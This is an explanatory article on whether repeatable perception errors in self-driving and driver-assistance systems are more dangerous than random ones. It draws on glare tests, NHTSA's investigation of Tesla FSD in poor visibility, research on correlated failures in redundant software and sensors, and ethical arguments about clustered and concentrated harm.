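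Cummings and colleagues, then at Duke University, designed a follow-up study for a road safety centre at the University of North Carolina to test the effect of the sun's height. In July and August 2021, one experienced driver drove six cars, three each of two models, along a 4.5-mile (7 km) stretch of east–west motorway at 70 miles per hour (113 km/h). Each car made ten runs in each direction with the sun between 4 and 20 degrees high and another ten in each direction with it above 40 degrees, for a total of 240 runs. The team counted how often the cars prompted the driver to touch the steering wheel.

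One model, which the team calls Model B, made 121 such requests with a low sun visible ahead and 44 with a high sun. Model A made 28 and 24, respectively. The team found that the pattern for Model B was highly statistically significant and suggested that the car might detect the greater risk and warn more often.

The intervals between requests suggest a simpler explanation: the requests came at a steady rate, and more of them coincided with a visible sun because a low sun is in front of the camera for more of the journey. Model B issued a request every 34.3 seconds on average in low sun and every 34.6 seconds in high sun. In low sun, the interval for each of its three cars differed by at most 0.3 seconds between driving into the sun and driving away from it. It is unclear why Model A did not show the same coincidence, though its figures rest on only 52 requests. Cars suspended their automatic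 steering only twice, both times in high sun.

The team also ran a pedestrian test, which showed that an error can repeat in ideal light. The sun was always above 40 degrees, so the test did not measure the effect of glare, but it is still one of the clearest measurements of repeatability available. An inflatable dummy in a shirt and jeans crossed a test track in front of a car travelling at 40 miles per hour (64 km/h). Model A showed no sign of detecting the dummy, gave no warning and did not brake in any of its 120 runs. If its r(c) had been 0.97, the chance of 120 misses in a row would have been about 3 per cent. The dummy may have looked unlike a person to the software, and its timing meant that it would just clear the car's path, so the result may not apply to real pedestrians.

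Model B detected the dummy in 99 per cent of its 123 runs. Two of the Model B cars nearly always braked, while the third braked in little more than half of its runs and detected the dummy about 100 feet (30 metres) later on average. As with the cracked lens, r(c) depended on the individual car. Each of the three cars also accelerated once while the dummy was present, at a different point in the sequence. These events look much more like random errors than Model A's misses do, although all three happened with normal lane markings.

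### NHTSA's investigation of glare, fog and dust

Crashes provide the evidence of misses in poor visibility that the motorway test could not. On 28 November 2023, a Tesla running FSD struck and killed a pedestrian. The car was a 2021 Model Y, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. Tesla filed the federally required crash report seven months later, on 27 June 2024.

The next day, Tesla began to develop an update to its degradation detection system, which is supposed to detect when camera images are too poor to rely on and warn the driver. Tesla had introduced the system in mid-2021, when it began to replace cameras and radar with cameras alone. According to Jalopnik, Elon Musk's reason at the time was that vision had become so good that radar reduced the signal-to-noise ratio.

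On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened investigation PE24031 into an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles. It had four crash reports. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), the document that opened the investigation, lists sun glare, fog and airborne dust as the kinds of condition involved. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another caused an injury.

By the time NHTSA closed this first stage on 18 March 2026, the count had risen to nine crashes, still with one death and one other injury. NHTSA's closing document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), describes two failures. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, FSD did not recognise common conditions that impaired its cameras, or warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed additional crashes in similar surroundings. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead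 or never detected it.

The two failures can share a cause because the software that assesses image quality uses the same image as the software that detects cars. A kind of glare that was rare in training can make both fail. The driver, who is supposed to be the backup, is looking into the same sun and may reasonably take the lack of a warning to mean that the system can handle the glare.

Tesla concluded that its update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Even in those three, the driver might still have crashed if the update had changed the warning. NHTSA also thinks the true number of crashes may be higher, because Tesla reported that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently.

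In an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla said it had developed a "direct photon-counting" capability that eliminates the degradation caused by glare. In March 2026, NHTSA still had no information on when Tesla had deployed it or in which cars. If the name means that the network receives the sensor's raw counts instead of a processed picture, the method could preserve faint differences that ordinary image processing discards. It could not recover detail from a sensor cell that was already full, and it would still count stray light from lens flare. A shorter exposure could keep cells from filling, but it would have the drawback in dark areas described above. Tesla could test its claim by driving the same route into the same sun with and without the new method, but no such test is public.

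NHTSA closed PE24031 and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, on the same day. An engineering analysis typically precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. EA26002 covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. It focuses on whether the system can detect degraded visibility and alert the driver in time to respond (NHTSA, 2026).

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests, published as NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Several bear directly on the steps from light to miss:

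- How far away can each sensor detect and classify an object in clear conditions, in fog, in smoke and in direct sunlight?
- How many examples of fog, glare and dust did the data for the degradation software contain, and how often did the software miss such conditions or report them wrongly?
- When Tesla changed FSD to brake less often for no reason in poor visibility, did it start to miss more real hazards?
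- Why did Tesla change the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and remove its chime?

NHTSA also requested everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. The document is not public, and its title alone doesn't show what Tesla concluded. Musk had replied to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight by saying that it "can operate in all conditions", and NHTSA asked whether Tesla considers this accurate.

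Tesla's response was due on 12 August 2026. Digital Trends reported after 13 October that the analysis was still under way, and no recall or published reply is known.

The nine crashes all happened in reduced visibility caused by glare, fog or dust, and of these only glare depends strongly on the sun's angle. NHTSA reported that the Joppa incidents happened at the same spot, but it has not reported this for any two of the nine crashes. Its summaries do not break the nine down by condition or give the number of uneventful drives through similar glare or fog, which is needed to estimate r(c). NHTSA has asked for the monthly mileage driven with FSD, but that total would not separate miles in glare from miles in good light.

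Its request for the coordinates, date and time of every crash is more useful for this purpose. Those three facts are enough to calculate the sun's elevation and azimuth at the moment of impact. Comparing the sun's position with the direction of the road and local weather records would show which cars had been driving into a low sun.

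## Why more frames and more sensors may not correct the error

A car that fails to detect an obstacle in one frame usually has dozens more frames before it must brake, and many cars also carry radar or lidar. These extra frames and sensors help less if they fail for the same reason as the first frame.

### Ten misses in a row

In a hypothetical example, a detector misses an obstacle in 1 per cent of frames, and the car crashes only after ten misses in a row. If misses are independent from frame to frame, the probability of ten in a row is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, so in practice it would never happen.

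Now suppose that the detector misses 90 per cent of frames in 1 per cent of approaches, perhaps those into a low sun, and about 0.1 per cent of frames in the rest. The average miss rate is still about 1 per cent. But the detector misses ten frames in a row in about 35 per cent of the difficult approaches (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), which is about 0.35 per cent of all approaches, or one in 290. Using 20 frames instead of ten would reduce the probability of missing every frame to 10⁻⁴⁰ if misses were independent, but here it reduces it only to about 0.12 per cent.

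Let q be the miss rate per frame in a given approach, and let E be the average over all approaches. The probability of n misses in a row is E[qⁿ], but assuming independence gives E[q]ⁿ. For two or more frames, E[qⁿ] is larger unless q is the same in every approach. In any approach where q is 1, extra frames make no difference.

How much q varies depends on the cause of the error. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) considers a car waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. A series of errors in an oncoming car's measured position can produce a wrong estimate of its speed, and the waiting car pulls out in front of it. The paper argues that each error is independent of the last if rain or snow disturbs the measurements, but that the problem continues in every frame if the oncoming car's surface reflects badly. It measures neither effect, and it somewhat oversimplifies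 the effect of rain and snow, because a downpour raises the miss rate of every frame in the approach even if the individual errors vary randomly.

In a case study, the same team calculated how often a car would fail to stop behind a stationary one. The car drives at up to 40 km/h and uses PointPillars, a network that finds objects in lidar data, at 10 frames per second. Its tracker, the software that follows objects from frame to frame, drops an object after nine consecutive misses. Five more missed frames interrupt the braking for long enough to cause a collision. The detector therefore has to miss the stationary car in at least 14 frames of an approach that lasts at most 55. In 1,479 test frames from uncrowded scenes, it missed the car ahead 5.2 per cent of the time, which the team raised to 6.7 per cent to allow for sampling error. If misses are independent from frame to frame, at least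 14 occur in at most one approach in 87,000.

Salay and colleagues concede that this works only for typical cars. If the detector misses an unusual car once, it will probably miss it in all later frames too. Suppose that 1 per cent of stationary cars are unusual. The detector could miss those in every frame, miss typical cars in 4.2 per cent of frames, and still average 5.2 per cent in the test. But at least one approach in 100 would contain 14 misses, and that rate is about 870 times the calculated limit. The tracker would not help, because it cannot track an object that the detector never found.

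Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, suggest that a car must travel 10 metres before a new frame counts as new evidence, though they call this an ad hoc assumption. The approach in the case study is about 35 metres long, so its 55 frames would amount to three or four separate observations. Even that estimate may be too high on a straight road into the sun, where glare can last for the whole approach.

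*Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020) avoids assuming that errors in different frames are independent. Unless one knows how the frames are related, one can say only that the probability of a miss in every frame is no higher than the lowest miss rate of any single frame. In the paper's example, that rate is below 0.001 and there is less than one obstacle per 100 km of road, so the car has less than one collision per 100,000 km. Adding frames does not lower this limit unless one of them has a lower miss rate. With ten frames at 0.001 each, the probability of missing the obstacle in all of them is at most 10⁻³ by this method and 10⁻³⁰ if the frames are independent, and the true value could be almost anywhere between. The paper assumes independence only to prove that a system is unsafe. If errors in successive frames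 tend to occur together, a system that would crash too often with independent frames is certainly not good enough.

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) treats a miss as a period of time instead of a series of frames. The team includes Oboril and Buerkle, whose earlier model treated every frame as a new situation. In the 2025 model, when a car driving fast between intersections overlooks a hazard, it does so for an average of 0.8 seconds. But in the part of the study that isolates perception failures, the team assumes that the car detects every hazard after a short delay. This rules out the outcome one would expect from a repeatable error, in which an obstacle stays undetected until impact.

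### The difficulty function

A second system is useful only when the first one fails, so its failure rate then matters more than its average failure rate. In 1985, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee worked out the consequences for N-version programming, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and a vote among the versions decides the result.

The difficulty function θ(x) is the probability that a program version fails on input x when it is picked at random from all the versions programmers might have written. In contrast, r(c) describes a single system. If half of the possible versions always fail on x and the other half never do, θ(x) is 0.5, but r is 1 for each version that fails and 0 for each of the others.

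Now pick two versions independently. On a given input x, both fail with probability θ(x) · θ(x), or θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs, weighted by how often they occur, gives E[θ²]. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

Multiplying the two failure rates gives E[θ]². The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. It is positive if some inputs are harder than others for everyone, even if the teams never talked to each other or made the same mistake.

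Suppose θ is 0.5 on 0.1 per cent of inputs and 0.0005 on the rest. The average version then fails on about 1 input in 1,000. Multiplying the failure rates of two versions suggests that both fail on one input in a million, but their actual joint failure rate is E[θ²], which is 0.001 × 0.25 plus a negligible amount, or about 250 in a million. Adding the second version therefore prevents about three quarters of failures, rather than the 99.9 per cent that multiplying the rates would suggest.

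In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the result to versions developed by different methods, each with its own difficulty function:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A · θ_B] = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, unlike the variance, can be negative. This happens when inputs that are hard for method A tend to be easy for method B, and the two versions then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. If B has the same failure rates as A in the example above, but a different 0.1 per cent of inputs are difficult for it, both versions fail on about 0.75 inputs in a million. That is a quarter fewer than under independence, and about 1/330 as many as with two versions of A.

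### Twenty-seven versions of one program

John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the best-known test of the independence assumption in 1986. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, without working together. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

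Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and only four failed on more than 1 input in 1,000. But at least two versions failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times as often as expected if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight versions failed.

Supporters of N-version programming, above all Algirdas Avižienis at the University of California, Los Angeles, objected that the students had not followed the method's strict development rules. They argued that better specifications and more thorough testing would have removed many of the shared faults. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only whether versions fail independently and had never claimed that a second version is useless. Their results support that reply, since a single version failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, and a random pair failed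 together on about 13.

The critics were right that student programs are a poor guide to the size of the effect in industry, but they had a weaker case against its existence. Knight, Leveson and Susan Brilliant examined the faults and found that some versions had failed together because unrelated mistakes happened to affect the same difficult inputs. Stricter rules against sharing ideas would not have prevented those failures. A later NASA experiment, with 20 versions from four universities, also found more joint failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. However, Eckhardt and Knight took part, so it was not a fully independent check.

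### Networks trained separately

Neural networks learn from examples, so two of them can acquire the same weakness even if their designers never meet. Gottschalk and colleagues, at the University of Wuppertal, measured this with the correlation ρ between two networks' errors. It is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. If both have the same error rate p, the probability that both are wrong is

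P(both wrong) = ρ · p(1 − p) + p²

When p is small, ρ is roughly the probability that the second network fails on an input that the first has got wrong.

The team trained pairs of small networks to classify handwritten letters, and other pairs to classify tiny colour photographs of animals and vehicles. It varied the training data, the networks' structure and the method of choosing their starting values, and repeated each combination ten times. Different structures and starting values had almost no effect on the correlation. Separate training data lowered it from 0.71 to 0.58 for letters and from 0.73 to 0.65 for photographs.

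This improvement is smaller than it looks, because the networks with separate data were also less accurate. According to the formula, the share of letters that both networks in a pair misread was about 6.5 per cent, whether or not they had shared training data. It would have been about 1 per cent if their errors had been independent. For photographs, separate data raised this share from about 22 to 26 per cent.

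The researchers then sorted the images into eight groups by how uncertain the networks were about them. In the most uncertain group, the correlation for networks with separate data was about 0.25, while in the most certain group it was close to 1. This fits the phone experiment by Cidon and colleagues, in which noise could change an answer only when the classifier was close to switching. Wrong labels may account for some of the agreement, though, since two networks that read a mislabelled letter correctly both count as wrong.

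A larger committee of networks did not solve the problem. In one experiment, five networks received the same picture of a letter. In another, five networks received views of a three-dimensional digit from five different angles, as a rough stand-in for five different sensors. The last row of the table shows the result expected from the individual error rates if the errors were independent.

| | Same picture of a letter | Five views of a digit |
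|---|---|---|
| Each network wrong | about 9% | 18–30% |
| Average correlation of errors | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| All five wrong, measured | 4% | 3% |
| All five wrong, if independent | 0.0006% | 0.1% |

Different views helped. All five networks failed together slightly less often than in the letter experiment, even though each one was much less accurate. Joint failures were still about 30 times as common as they would have been if the networks had failed independently. In the letter experiment, a majority vote barely improved accuracy. At least three of the five networks were right 92 per cent of the time, compared with about 91 per cent for a single network.

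Gottschalk and colleagues also tried to make two networks err differently by penalising shared mistakes during training. They got the correlation below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91 to about 72 per cent. The pair performed best with a mild penalty, which gave a correlation of about 0.5 and raised joint accuracy by almost one percentage point.

The pictures were only 28 or 32 pixels wide, or were projections of a coarse 16-point grid, and the team warns that the results do not apply directly to cameras, lidar and radar. Larger detectors can also fail together, as all five did with the partly hidden stop sign in the road test by Vassilev and colleagues.

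### Cameras, radar and lidar

Different sensors should do better than different networks because their weaknesses have different physical causes. Vaicenavicius and colleagues argue that lighting determines a camera's signal but should not change a lidar's. For a given scene and atmospheric conditions, they expect any remaining noise in the two sensors to be at most very weakly related.

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that two software versions fail independently on any given input, so the dependence between them came entirely from variation between inputs. Even if this assumption holds for sensors, two sensors may still fail together too often if the scenes and weather that are hard for one are also hard for the other. A low sun is hard for a camera but doesn't affect radar, so this pair benefits from a negative covariance between their difficulties. Dense fog is hard for both a camera and a lidar.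 All three sensors may miss a thin cable, because it fills few pixels, is hit by few laser pulses and returns a weak radar echo.

A rare weakness shared by two sensors can outweigh the benefit of their other weaknesses being different. In the example above, the two versions with different difficult inputs could be a camera that struggles in low sun and a lidar that struggles in heavy spray. They fail together on 0.75 inputs in a million. If dense fog affects 1 input in 100,000 and each sensor independently fails on half of those, fog adds 2.5 joint failures per million. This more than quadruples the total, although it increases each sensor's own failure rate by only half a per cent.

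To test whether a real vehicle's sensors fail independently, researchers would need to measure how often its camera and its radar or lidar miss the same object in each kind of light and weather, then compare that rate with the product of their separate miss rates. Vaicenavicius and colleagues argue from physics and do not report such measurements. The experiment with five views of a digit does not provide this test either, because all five networks received projections of the same clean object.

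The software can also remove some of the independence between sensors. Many designs feed camera, radar and lidar data into a single network. Weast (2020) argues in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* that the sensors in such a system overlap but are not independent, because the system relies on all of them at once. Mud on the camera lens can then spoil the whole picture of the surroundings. He proposes two channels, one with only cameras and one with radar and lidar, each able to drive the car alone.

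Separate sensor channels still feed the same planning software. Another sensor would probably not have helped the two Waymo cars in Phoenix, because they wrongly predicted how the towed pickup would move. The channels may also share a map, or training data that lacks the same kind of object.

If either channel can trigger the brakes, the car also brakes for false alarms from both. Weast considers this mainly uncomfortable, as long as the drivers behind keep a safe distance, but Vaicenavicius and colleagues note that needless braking can cause a collision with a following vehicle. Requiring both channels to agree would reduce false alarms, but the car would then fail to brake if either channel missed a hazard.

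### Multiplying the failure rates

Weast, who worked at Intel, calculates that if each of two channels fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, both fail together once in 100 million hours. This holds only if the channels fail independently, and he bases that independence on their separate design.

The result also depends on the unit of time. Multiplying failure rates per hour treats any two failures in the same hour as a joint failure. The same calculation per minute gives one joint failure in 6 billion hours. An encounter with an obstacle is a better unit than an hour or a minute, because a backup fails when both channels miss the same obstacle.

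Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, made a similar argument in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017). The paper sets a target of one fatality per billion hours of driving, which would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles, to test directly. It proposes using "at least two independent subsystems to detect any one object", and claims that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving are then enough.

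Two independent subsystems need less test data than a single system because each only has to meet the square root of the target failure rate. If each fails once in about 32,000 hours, the product of their rates is one in a billion per hour. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a subsystem fails no more than once in 32,000 hours requires about three times as many hours without a failure, or roughly 100,000. Both subsystems can be tested on the same recordings.

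The argument requires only approximate independence, meaning that joint failures are at most c times as frequent as the product of the two subsystems' failure rates, where c is a modest constant. If c is 10, slightly better subsystems make up the difference. But for rare failures, even a c of 10 is a strict condition, because when one subsystem fails, the other must fail in no more than about one in 3,200 cases.

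The following table applies the Wuppertal formula to two subsystems that each fail once in 32,000 hours:

| Correlation of failures | Joint failures per billion hours | c |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | about 320 | about 320 |
| 0.25 (as with five views of a digit) | about 7,900 | about 7,900 |
| 0.58 (as with letters and separate training data) | about 18,000 | about 18,000 |

The last two correlations come from networks that were wrong on 10 to 30 per cent of inputs. The correlation for a camera and a radar that fail once in years of driving will probably differ, and may be far lower. But even a correlation of 0.01, which most researchers would call negligible, makes joint failures hundreds of times as frequent as the target allows.

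Gottschalk and colleagues calculated that showing the correlation is low enough would take a manufacturer about as much data as the direct test that redundancy was supposed to replace. The 100,000 hours of recordings are far too few. If the two subsystems never failed together in that time, a tester could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that joint failures occur fewer than about 30,000 times per billion hours. Every row of the table meets that limit, so the result would not rule out any of them.

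## Is a repeatable error more dangerous than a random one?

A fair comparison of repeatable and random errors holds their frequency equal, but the answer depends on whether that means the frequency of misses or of accidents. If two detectors miss the same share of camera frames, the one with repeatable errors is much worse, because its misses persist across frames and sensors and more of them end in a crash. Comparing systems that cause the same average number of accidents already accounts for most of that difference. Whether a repeatable error is worse even then is still disputed.

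"More dangerous" can mean three things:

- more expected harm, which is the average number of deaths and injuries
- a greater chance of many accidents together
- harm concentrated on the same people

A repeatable error and a random one initially have the same expected harm, but the repeatable one often does less harm over time because engineers can find and fix it. However, it is more likely to cause many accidents close together if many vehicles meet the conditions that trigger it before anyone intervenes. It also usually concentrates harm where those conditions occur.

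### The argument and its objections

The case against repeatable errors rests on five premises, each open to an objection:

| Premise | Objection |
|---|---|
| All vehicles in a fleet run the same software, so they all miss the same things. | Lenses, cameras and software versions differ, and even cars of the same model can perform differently, as in the dummy test by Cummings and colleagues. |
| Vehicles meet the same configuration in quick succession, so accidents come in groups. | Some configurations are so brief or rare that only one vehicle meets them. |
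| A group of accidents is worse than the same number spread over years. | Each death matters equally, whenever it happens. |
| The harm falls on the same people, which is unfair. | Human drivers also endanger some people far more than others. |
| The fleet goes on making the error until somebody changes something. | A repeatable error is easier to reproduce, avoid and repair than a random one. |

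Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a legal scholar at the University of Miami, give the fullest defence of the premise about shared software in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024). They point out that putting one computer driver in every vehicle lets the whole fleet learn from a mistake but also gives it a common cause of failure. Their examples include a power cut that disables traffic signals, an overloaded mobile network and a botched software update, any of which could affect hundreds of cars at once. A bad update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company withdrew it. Forecasts that assume random, independent failures would not account for such a cluster.

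### Two fleets with the same average

Two hypothetical fleets each average one accident a year. The first has accidents at random. For the second, there is a 5 per cent chance each year that a bad configuration appears, perhaps because road crews start using a new kind of barrier. If it appears, it causes 20 accidents on average before the year ends, and 5 per cent of 20 is 1.

Random accidents follow a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that occur at a steady average rate. Its variance equals its mean, so the first fleet has a variance of 1. If accidents within a bad year also follow a Poisson distribution, the second fleet's variance is the sum of the scatter within bad years and the gap between bad years and good ones:

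Var(N) = 0.05 × 20 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 20² = 1 + 19 = 20

| In a given year | Random errors | Repeatable error |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of accidents | 1 | 1 |
| Variance | 1 | 20 |
| Chance of no accidents | 37% | 95% |
| Chance of one to four | 63% | about 1 in a million |
| Chance of five or more | 0.37% | 5% |
| Chance of ten or more | about 1 in 9 million | 5% |

The fleet with the repeatable error is about 14 times as likely as the other to have five or more accidents in a year. But it has no accidents in 19 years out of 20, so most of the time it looks safer.

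Repeatability alone does not produce this result. If the average stays at one accident a year and each appearance of the configuration causes *a* accidents on average, the variance is exactly *a*. An error that recurs every time but affects only one vehicle before the barrier or the light changes produces the same variance as random errors. Accidents cluster when many vehicles pass through the configuration before somebody stops them. At Tolleson, Amazon stopped flying after two drones had hit the crane.

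### Whether many deaths together are worse

*Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) defines one distribution of deaths as more catastrophic than another if the two have the same average but the first is more spread out. By this definition, the fleet with the repeatable error has the more catastrophic distribution.

For two people with fixed individual risks, the definition agrees with intuition. Bernard and colleagues prove that making the distribution more catastrophic is equivalent to making the two risks more correlated, and to making it more likely that both people die. If one person has a 1 in 2 chance of dying and the other a 1 in 4 chance, the expected number of deaths is always 0.75. The chance that both die is 1 in 8 if the risks are independent, but correlation can move it anywhere from zero to 1 in 4.

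With three people the equivalence fails. The paper compares two situations that both average 1.8 deaths:

| Number of deaths | Situation 1 | Situation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20% |
| One | 60% | 0% |
| Two | 0% | 60% |
| Three | 40% | 20% |

The death of all three people is more likely in situation 1, but the death of at least two is twice as likely in situation 2, so neither situation is more catastrophic by the definition. Anyone who claims that an error is more likely to cause "many" accidents therefore has to say how many. In the fleet example, random errors make at least one accident more likely, while the repeatable error makes five or more accidents more likely.

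A risk-neutral judge, who counts only expected deaths, has no reason to prefer either fleet. There is only weak evidence that most people dread large accidents and would give something up to avoid them. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) reviews studies of such attitudes from psychology, behavioural economics and the decision sciences, and reports more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it.

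Some evidence points the other way. Abbott (1982) compared the certain death of one unknown person in a group of N with an independent 1/N risk of death for each person. Both options average one death, but the independent risks could result in no deaths or several. A majority showed catastrophe aversion, which here means preferring the certain loss of one life. Abbott limited the finding to choices of this kind, so it does little to offset a review of the wider literature.

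Clustering matters more clearly if it makes accidents more harmful. When 20 cars crash in one city on one evening, ambulances arrive late and hospitals fill up. Suppose that the first five accidents of the evening do one unit of harm each, and every later one does two. A bad year then causes 35 units of harm instead of 20, and the expected harm of the repeatable error rises to 1.75 units a year, compared with almost exactly 1 for random errors. Even a risk-neutral judge has to count this extra harm. But if the 20 accidents are weeks apart, the effect disappears.

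Loss of trust could add to the harm. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self Driving Car Deployment*, write that every publicised incident reduces confidence in the industry. If self-driving cars save lives on balance, a cluster of crashes that delays their adoption also leads to deaths the cars would have prevented. Nobody has measured how large this effect is.

### Harm to the same people

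Suppose a fleet of self-driving cars kills an average of one pedestrian a year in a city of a million people. If its errors are random and all residents walk equally often, each faces a yearly risk of one in a million. If it fails only at a single crossing that 500 people use equally often, each of them faces a yearly risk of 1 in 500. The expected number of deaths is the same, but those 500 people bear all the risk, and some of them may never ride in the cars.

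People seem to care whether risks are shared fairly. In *Equity in Social Risk*, Keller and Sarin (1988) found that people who judged policies involving a risk of death considered how the deaths were distributed as well as how many there were. This makes unfairness a firmer objection to repeatable errors than dread of large accidents is.

Koopman calls patterns of incidents that share a characteristic "risk hot spots". In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he imagines that every car in the United States becomes autonomous overnight and road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000. But all 10,000 victims are children on marked crossings in school zones, hit by speeding cars that have just run a red light. He doubts that the public would accept this, even with 30,000 fewer deaths a year.

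The example is effective, but it combines several wrongs. The victims are children, the cars break the law, and more pedestrians die than before (7,522 died in 2022, according to Koopman). Any one of these would cause outrage even if the error did not repeat. Repetition would also make the problem unusually easy to fix, because engineers would know where to look. Koopman stresses that the scenario is extreme and that he does not expect it.

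Koopman and Widen cite a milder case from another researcher, Goodall, in which autonomous vehicles kill 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. This saves 900 lives overall but may still be unacceptable. The case is an argument against shifting risk onto pedestrians, which a fleet with purely random errors could also do if it failed to detect pedestrians more often than cars.

Research on hiring and lending offers a parallel to shared driving software. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani (2022) studied whether decision-makers who share data or models harm the same people. Sharing training data reliably had this effect in tests on standard algorithmic fairness datasets. Results were mixed for systems built on the same large pretrained model, because the effect depended heavily on how developers had adapted it.

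Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that worries about shared algorithms are overstated. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of applicants will go without one whether or not all employers use the same algorithm. This argument does not apply to roads, because the number of collisions is not fixed. They also concede that a shared algorithm would leave more people without a job if every employer hired everyone above a fixed score. A detector that reports every object scoring above a fixed cut-off works in much the same way.

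One difference, though, counts in favour of shared driving software. An applicant needs only one employer to accept them, whereas a pedestrian needs every car to detect them. Suppose that 10,000 pedestrians each encounter 100 cars a year, and that the car fails to detect the pedestrian in 1 encounter in 10,000. If the misses were random, they would affect about 100 different people. If the software always failed to detect one particular person, all 100 misses would involve that person. If every miss were fatal, the random errors would kill about 100 people and the repeatable error would kill one. This advantage disappears if the error depends on a place or a type of clothing, because new people keep using the same crossing or wearing the same clothing.

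Spreading harm more evenly can also make accidents more clustered. In 1980 Ralph Keeney proved in *Equity and Public Risk* that a preference for spreading risk evenly conflicts with an aversion to catastrophes. His result assumes that people's risks are independent, and Bernard and colleagues show that the conflict can disappear if they are not. A repeatable error at one busy crossing is a plausible example. Sending the cars along many other streets would spread the remaining risk more evenly and keep them from all meeting the same bad configuration.

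### The case for judging fleets by their average

Supporters of autonomous vehicles often argue that the vehicles should be judged by total deaths. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, quotes a neurosurgeon who called driverless cars a "public health breakthrough" in the *New York Times*. The surgeon notes that more than 39,000 Americans died in vehicle crashes the previous year, and that researchers end a medical trial early when a treatment works so well that withholding it would be unethical. On this view, rejecting autonomous vehicles because the remaining deaths follow a pattern would mean accepting more deaths overall.

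Schneier contrasts this with a passage from a forthcoming book, *Driving Intelligence: The Green Book*, whose co-author thinks a drug trial with so many deaths would have been halted. Several readers replied below the post that trials depend on whether more patients die with the treatment than without it. They are right about trials, but medicine does not rely on averages alone. A drug that saves lives overall can still be wrong for patients with a certain allergy, and doctors withhold it from those patients while it stays on the market. The same reasoning applies to closing one road to a fleet for an hour each morning.

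Human drivers also fail in patterns. Koopman notes that the industry advertises this when it says that computers do not drive drunk or distracted. Low sun dazzles people too, so the same bend can be dangerous for both human drivers and autonomous cars. But people do not all fail together. Suppose, with deliberately high figures, that 20 people drive round a bend into the sun and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of crashing. On average one crashes, and the chance of five or more crashes is about 0.3 per cent. Now suppose that 20 cars running the same software drive round the bend instead, and there is a 5 per cent chance that this software cannot handle it. The average is still one crash, but there is a 5 per cent chance that all 20 cars crash.

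Koopman treats an average crash rate no worse than that of human drivers as one of several conditions a fleet must meet. Others include shifting no risk onto an identifiable group and having no known defect that would justify a recall. Once a fleet meets them all, he sees no reason to hold it back for being imperfect.

He also describes a fleet in which every car in a city drives as well as an ordinary 18-year-old, with poor judgement in many small ways but no specific fault that anyone could identify and repair. US recalls address particular defects, so they would not fix this, and the roads could stay more dangerous for years. The fleet's errors are close to purely random, so a regulator would have to look at the average to notice the problem, although the average alone would not reveal the 500 people at the crossing.

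### When repair outweighs a higher accident rate

Suppose that a random error does harm *h* every year for a service life of *L* years, for a total of *hL*. A repeatable error does *k* times as much harm each year, but only until engineers repair it after *T* years, for a total of *khT*. The repeatable error does less harm overall if *khT* is less than *hL*, which simplifies to

kT < L

If a repeatable error and a random one cause equal harm per year (*k* = 1), the repeatable error causes less total harm as long as it is completely repaired before the end of the service life. If the service life is ten years and the repair takes six months, the repeatable error can cause up to 20 times as much harm per year before its total harm exceeds that of the random error.

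Waymo finished updating its cars 32 days after they hit the towed pickup in Phoenix. With that repair time and a service life of five years, *k* could be as high as 57. This understates the danger of the repeatable error, because *T* starts when the faulty software enters service, not when the first accident occurs. Other repairs take much longer. NHTSA was still investigating Tesla's handling of glare and fog more than two years after the fatal crash of November 2023.

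When a configuration appears rarely, counting accidents is easier than counting years. In the fleet example, the bad configuration causes 20 accidents if nobody intervenes. If the operator stops the cars after the third accident and keeps them away from the configuration, the average falls from 1 accident a year to at most 0.15. For the fleet with random errors, stopping after three accidents would help only while the cars stood still, because the operator would have nothing specific to avoid. But the operator needs time between accidents to respond, and could not prevent any of the 20 if all the cars met the new barrier within the same minute.

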